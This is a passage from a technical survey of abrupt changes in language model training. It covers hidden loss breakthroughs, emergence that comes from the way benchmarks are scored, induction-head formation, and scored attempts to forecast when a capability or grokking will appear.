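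### Hidden steps in small language models

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes without specifying the skills in advance. They estimated how much of each example's change in loss came from movement along high-curvature directions in weight space, then grouped examples whose losses changed together along a direction.

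One test used a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but did not isolate carrying. In the best group, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% using the new method. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000, but 36% of the new method's groups had their sharpest change after that point, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

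In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found grammatical groups, such as predictions of "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their losses changed abruptly along particular directions while their total losses stayed smooth.

These steps happened over training time, so they do not show that there are thresholds in n. A step along one direction may also not produce a new ability, because movement along other directions can offset it. The carrying result is stronger evidence because carrying is a recognisable skill that the researchers could label independently.

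### Power laws without independent skills

On its own, a smooth power law is not evidence for discrete skills, because other mechanisms can produce it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent that describes how loss falls with more data, without any fitted parameters. It uses two properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The predictions closely matched the loss curves of models trained on two text collections.

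More data plausibly reveal weaker correlations, which lets a model use more distant context. This could happen gradually, but the theory doesn't rule out thresholds, because it predicts the total loss and not how a network learns each pattern.

The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantisation model for ignoring how skills build on one another, and notes that the groups found afterwards often do not correspond to interpretable skills. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. If an ability needs the skills ranked 10, 100 and 1,000 in the table above, it appears only at about 8.3 million examples, when the model learns the skill ranked 1,000.

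Researchers still use the simple version. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to explain why an architecture that can solve more kinds of problems also has a smoothly lower loss on ordinary text.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring (recounted in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues). Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the score is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

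| Accuracy per token | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement on single tokens therefore looks like a long failure followed by rapid success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an even simpler case, in which a model's underlying score rises with the logarithm of its size, but the benchmark records only whether that score exceeds a pass mark. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1, although nothing in the model changes suddenly.

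Zhao adds that averaging over easy and hard questions can mislead. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the easy questions and rises from 10% to 30% on the hard ones, overall accuracy stays at 45%. When accuracy on the easy questions recovers, overall accuracy suddenly starts to rise, although the model had already been improving on the hard ones. Zhao recommends checking any reported jump by using a continuous score, separating the results by difficulty and trying different prompts.

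Barez and colleagues accept that the way models are scored explains some of the reported jumps, but they argue that sharp changes also occur in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in networks' internal representations. The copying circuit in softmax attention is a clear example, because the loss itself dropped abruptly at about 300 training sequences.

A jump that comes from scoring can still matter in practice, since one wrong digit makes a calculation wrong. But it is easier to predict than a jump in the loss on the relevant examples, because the accuracy per token already improves before the jump and can be extrapolated.

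### Gradual parts and an abrupt whole

Even a real jump in loss can happen without any single component changing abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this in two-layer transformers. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then a third character that matched one of them, and the network had to give the matching label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the network could not memorise them.

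At first the network chose between the two labels at chance, with 50% accuracy. Then the loss suddenly fell to almost zero as induction heads formed. Several heads did the same job, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and so did the other heads together.

Barez and colleagues attribute the jump to the combined effect of many heads that change gradually. But addition alone can't explain it, because an average of several curves never rises faster than the steepest of them. Singh and colleagues themselves suggest that the jump comes from the way parts of the circuit work together. By holding selected internal signals fixed throughout training, they identified three parts that developed smoothly, including one that copies the label to the output.

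A model's success rate on a task could rise slowly at first and then quickly, even if its success rate on each part of the task rises steadily. Suppose a task requires three parts to work, and each works independently of the others. If each part works 20% of the time, the whole task works 0.8% of the time. At 50% each, it works 12.5% of the time, and at 80% each, about 51%.

Zhao describes a related model based on *percolation*, the sudden appearance of a large connected cluster in a network of random links. The nodes are regularities in the data, and a link between two nodes means that the trained model can combine them. In a very large random network with an average of 0.9 links per node, every cluster contains a negligible share of the nodes. With 1.1 links, the largest cluster contains 18% of them, and with 1.5 it contains 58%. An ability that needs many connected regularities could therefore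 appear quickly even if the trained model learns links at a steady rate.

### Structures with a high fixed cost

The quantisation model treats every skill as the same size, so the most common skills are always learned first. But a structure that takes many bits to store, however often it is used, can be learned much later than its usefulness suggests. Suppose that storing the answer to one addition problem takes 10 bits, while a general procedure for addition takes 10,000. The procedure takes fewer bits than the stored answers only when there are more than 1,000 problems. Half of the procedure may be useless on its own, in which case the network cannot gain its benefits gradually.

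Under the phase-competition formula, the delay can be long. In the example where n* is about 4,170, the better phase has a learning coefficient higher by 5. If the difference were 500, n* would be about 671,000.

Model size can impose a similar threshold. Take the skill frequencies from the earlier table, and suppose that each skill occupies one unit of a network's capacity. A new mechanism occupies 500 units and solves 0.2% of the examples, none of which other skills cover. In a network with 1,000 units, the mechanism would displace skills that cover 1% of the examples, so the network would solve fewer examples overall. With 10,000 units, it would displace skills that cover only 0.02%, so the network would solve more.

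The mechanism becomes worthwhile at about 2,350 units, where the best network with it and the best network without it have the same loss. At that size, the best solution changes suddenly from 500 skills to one mechanism, but the lowest achievable loss does not jump and its curve only becomes steeper.

This argument is based more on reasoning than on measurements. Induction circuits are a possible example, because Singh and colleagues presume that neither of the two kinds of attention head in the circuit is useful without the other. But the language model with 3.4 million parameters also formed an induction circuit, so the capacity it needs before it becomes useful cannot be very large.

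### What a forecast would need

Predicting a sudden change from phase competition would require knowing the loss and the learning coefficient of a phase the network has not yet entered. The current loss curve contains neither, and estimates of the local learning coefficient describe only the solution training has already reached.

Small errors in estimating the loss can also cause large errors in estimating n*. In the example with an n* of about 4,170, suppose the current phase has a loss of 2.00 and the next one has a loss of 1.99. A forecaster who misjudges the new phase's loss by 0.005 (about 0.25%) would estimate n* as about 2,620 or 9,118, depending on the direction of the error.

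Michaud and colleagues suggest the easier approach of estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. If a skill helps with one token in 10 million, and similar skills took 1,000 relevant tokens to learn, it should appear after about 10 billion training tokens. The forecaster does not need to know the future phase's total loss, and a 10% error in the frequency changes the forecast by only about 10%. However, the forecaster has to recognise the tokens that a skill would help with before any model has the skill, and has to assume that learning it takes no more relevant tokens than the skills used for comparison. For a structure that needs far more, the predicted point would be much too early.

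## Attempts to predict when a structure will appear

A few researchers have predicted when a structure or ability would appear and then checked the prediction. The best predictions relied on knowing how the structure forms, or on measuring smaller models after making the task easier. None of these predictions used a measure of effective dimension.

### An early attention head as a warning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) showed that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, form abruptly during training. They rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the appearance of this earlier head to forecast the point in training when each run would learn to copy.

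Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random seed. The other 15 were negative controls, which show how often a warning sign appears in models where induction heads could not develop. Ten of these trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer.

The event was the step at which the model's loss on a sequence became at least 2 nats lower if it had seen the sequence before. In the 30 ordinary runs, this happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a first-layer head reached a set score for attending to the previous token. The median alarm came 975 steps before the event, or about 15% of the steps from the start of training to the event. The rank correlation between alarm times and event times was 0.977.

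A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps. The loss reached the threshold only once the model was already learning to copy, because copying made the loss drop. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the runs, so an alarm that went off at the moment of every event would score a perfect 1 and give no warning. Howe therefore argues that researchers should always report ranking and warning time together.

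Howe proposes several other standards for scoring a forecast:

- The event needs a fixed definition. Half of a run's highest score is a poor one, because nobody knows the highest score until the run ends and a single outlier can change it.
- Researchers should choose thresholds on one set of runs and test them on another, with at least five negative controls in each and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.
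- The forecast should be an interval, and researchers should report how often the event falls inside it.
- The final test should use new runs, after the researchers have published the rule.

Howe's interval ran from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. Since the events were spread over 1,750 steps, this was much more precise than giving every run the same wide range. Howe calibrated the interval on half of the 30 runs, then tested it on the other half and, unchanged, on two new configurations.

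| Test | Events inside the interval | Median warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original configuration | 15 of 15 | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 steps | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 steps | 0 of 3 |

These are good results, but the samples are small. An interval that contained only 75% of events in the long run would still contain ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

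### What broke the rule

The negative controls in these tests were easy to pass, because the previous-token head never formed in the runs without repetition. Howe therefore designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps even when nothing repeats. In ten runs where induction heads could not develop, the previous-token head still formed, so the rule gave ten false alarms.

Requiring a second sign fixed this. The alarm now went off only when the head had formed and the model's outputs showed the first traces of copying. It gave no false alarms in either language. In ten runs that learned to copy, it ranked the events perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. The early traces of copying were not enough on their own, because in the original language they did not help predict the timing.

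The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 84%. Howe used this to make a new rule that the event comes at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. The event fell within that range in all five runs at a new learning rate.

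The new rule is more robust but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval from about 6,100 to 7,480. This is more than four times as wide as the original interval and nearly as wide as the whole spread of events in the first 30 runs.

Howe found the same trade-off in 466 runs of grokking. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning, with few false alarms. The forecaster failed when Howe held the overall size of the weights fixed, because it had used that size to rule out false alarms. Thresholds fitted on one kind of task did not transfer to another.

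### Timing from the training settings

Some forecasts need no measurements during training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads begin to form:

updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. They fitted it to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

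With sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs fewer updates but more text, about 407 million tokens instead of 46 million. Since the models saw their data only once, these token counts are also values of n. A data-driven transition of the posterior would happen at the same n whatever the batch size. The ninefold difference therefore suggests that the optimiser strongly affects when induction heads form.

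Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both numbers include the known tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. In a stricter test, the formula predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit and explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

For the Pythia models' settings, the formula predicts that induction heads begin to form after 0.8 to 0.9 billion tokens. In five series of Pythia checkpoints, Howe found almost no sign of them at 1.07 billion tokens and a strong effect at 2.1 billion. The prediction was therefore somewhat early, even though Pythia models were among those used to fit the formula.

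The statistics of the training text affect whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token had already appeared in the sequence and how often such a token was followed by the same token as before. According to the boundary they fitted, induction heads form when 1% of tokens are repeats only if the continuation is the same about 89% of the time, but 16% is enough when 90% of tokens are repeats.

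The effect of sequence length may not carry over to other tasks. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer sequences delayed induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer sequences make the right earlier token harder to find, but that in ordinary text this matters less than the extra repetition and the larger number of tokens per update.

A formula based on settings also gives the same prediction for every random seed, so it can't account for differences between seeds. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. On one repetition task, some of the smaller models learned early, some learned late and some never learned. All ten seeds succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters.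 Larger models learned earlier on average. This differs from Aoyama and colleagues' result, perhaps because Baherwani and colleagues scored the answer to a single prompt instead of the strength of the attention heads.

### Predictions from smaller models

Other researchers predict the ability of a large model from smaller ones. Small models often score near zero on hard tasks, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an early solution, a 2024 method called PassUntil, which measures very small success rates by sampling answers to each problem until the model gets one right. This takes a lot of computation when success is rare.

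Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, finetuned weak models on examples of a task. With more examples, models taken from earlier in pretraining began to score above chance. The researchers fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to a model that sees only the few examples in its prompt. They used it to predict the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, so the prediction combines the effects of model size and n.

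Predictions based on checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters came within 0.1 nats of this loss on four benchmarks. Without the later checkpoints, the predictions still worked with about a quarter of the necessary computing power on two benchmarks and about half on the other two. Predictions made any earlier were unreliable.

An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 models would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest version. They estimated that reaching this loss would take 325 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion in the largest version. By that estimate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in size. Nobody could check the prediction because no such model existed.

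van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, made the task easier without retraining the models. They showed each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and varied the amount of help. Suppose that a certain amount of help improves accuracy as much as a thousandfold increase in computing power. A small model's score with that help then indicates how a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power would do without it.

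They tested this on Delphi, a series of language models trained with the same recipe and increasing amounts of computing power. They predicted the largest model's accuracy on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. The actual accuracy was 25.9%, and an ordinary extrapolation was 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary extrapolation.

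The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the ordinary extrapolation was a simple curve fitted to scores near zero. In one case that curve predicted almost 100% when the true value was 12%. The large models also already existed, so this was a test on held-out models, not a forecast. Using a single random seed at each level of computing power raised the mean error for Delphi from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

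Neither method varies the number of relevant training examples separately from everything else. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, come closer. They left the training text unchanged but removed most of the examples of one skill from the loss, so that the model read them without learning to predict them. For chess, the skill was responding to a check. They then compared models with the same loss on everything else. If a fraction f of the examples remains, their formula is

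odds of success = f × (odds with all examples) + (1 − f) × (odds with none)

For example, suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time (odds of 9) when trained on all the relevant examples and 50% of the time (odds of 1) when trained on none of them. Keeping 10% of the examples then gives odds of 1.8, or a success rate of 64%. A forecast based only on the frequency of relevant examples would miss the part of the skill that the model learns from the rest of the data.

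Marosi and Antal used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict how much removing training examples would delay six skills in models with 7 billion. They measured the delay by how much further the loss on other text had to fall before each skill appeared, and the mean error of their predictions was 0.058 nats. The method requires a large model trained on all the examples for comparison, so it predicts the delay but not when a skill first appears.

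### Warnings from the geometry of the network

The forecasts so far are each for a specific ability. A more general signal would help predict abilities that nobody has thought to test. Most attempts to find such a signal have studied grokking over the course of training.

In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) measured how well a network's internal features separate the possible answers, and raised an alarm when the distance between the features for different answers, relative to the spread within each answer, reached 2.5 times an early baseline. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the alarm preceded generalisation by 950 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 250. Always guessing the average time of generalisation would have given a typical error of about 470 steps, so the alarm roughly halved the error. However, the alarm came about 400 steps before generalisation for modular addition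 and 14,800 steps before it for a problem about combining permutations, so an observer would need to know the usual delay for a task to predict when the network would generalise. The study also had no negative controls.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much swapping the order of two training steps changes the resulting weights. This signal is related to curvature, because the order would make no difference if the slope of the loss were the same everywhere. On a task of translating commands into actions, the signal rose before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised.

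Xu also fitted a formula to the warning time:

warning time = 0.149 × t^1.18

where t is the step at which the network generalises. An observer does not know t in advance, and the signal is not very informative about it. By this formula, the signal rises at about step 730 in a run that generalises at step 1,700, and at about step 2,300 in one that generalises at step 20,000. A threefold difference in the alarm therefore corresponds to a twelvefold difference in the event. Above about 39,000 steps, the formula gives a warning longer than the whole run, although the slowest run took around 115,000.

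The same signal gives false alarms. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that the signal rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation in 12 runs on modular arithmetic. It also rose 30- to 50-fold on two problems where the networks never generalised. The curves for the two groups overlapped early in training and separated later.

### Forecasts from effective dimension

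The signal most closely related to the measures of effective dimension is based on a heat capacity. Howe, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) tested it in four settings in *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*, but did not report warning times, false-alarm rates, intervals or comparisons with simpler signals. The signal may still be useful, but those results do not show how well it predicts when a structure will appear.

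In physics, heat capacity often peaks at a transition. The learning capacity C(n), which is a heat capacity with n in place of inverse temperature, should do the same when the posterior switches between two phases. If p is the probability of the new phase, the switch adds

p(1 − p) × (n × difference in loss − difference in λ)²

to the capacity. In the earlier example, where the losses differ by 0.01, the learning coefficients by 5 and n* is about 4,170, this gives the following values.

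| n | Probability of the new phase | Added learning capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.004% | 0.03 |
| 3,500 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
| 3,900 | 9% | 92 |
| 4,170 | 50% | 337 |

The peak is very large, but it is almost undetectable at 3,000 examples, more than two thirds of the way to the transition. It is also just the drop in test loss, so it would have much the same weakness as the loss threshold in Howe's experiment. A sampler that stays near the current weights would miss the peak because it never reaches the new phase.

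Hessian-based measures have not yet provided a tested warning either. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that a dimension computed from the Hessian's eigenvalues captured the suddenness of grokking better than the other measures it compared. This describes the transition but does not predict when it will happen. Howe tested another kind of spectral signal, which needed no labelled data. It at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning of grokking, but in a follow-up test planned in advance, it gave false alarms in runs that never generalised. Much of what it had detected was Howe's own changes to the training procedure.

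Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated using the local learning coefficient (LLC) to predict a structure before it appears. A short literature search found no scored forecast that used the LLC, the learning capacity or a Hessian count, although the search terms did not include the learning capacity by name.

Researchers could test the LLC on Howe's task, for which Howe trained all the models on a single consumer graphics card. The language designed to produce false alarms would be the hardest test. Howe's first rule failed there even though it tracked one specific head, whereas the LLC reflects every change in the network at once. To be useful, the LLC would have to change differently depending on whether a previous-token head will lead to induction heads.
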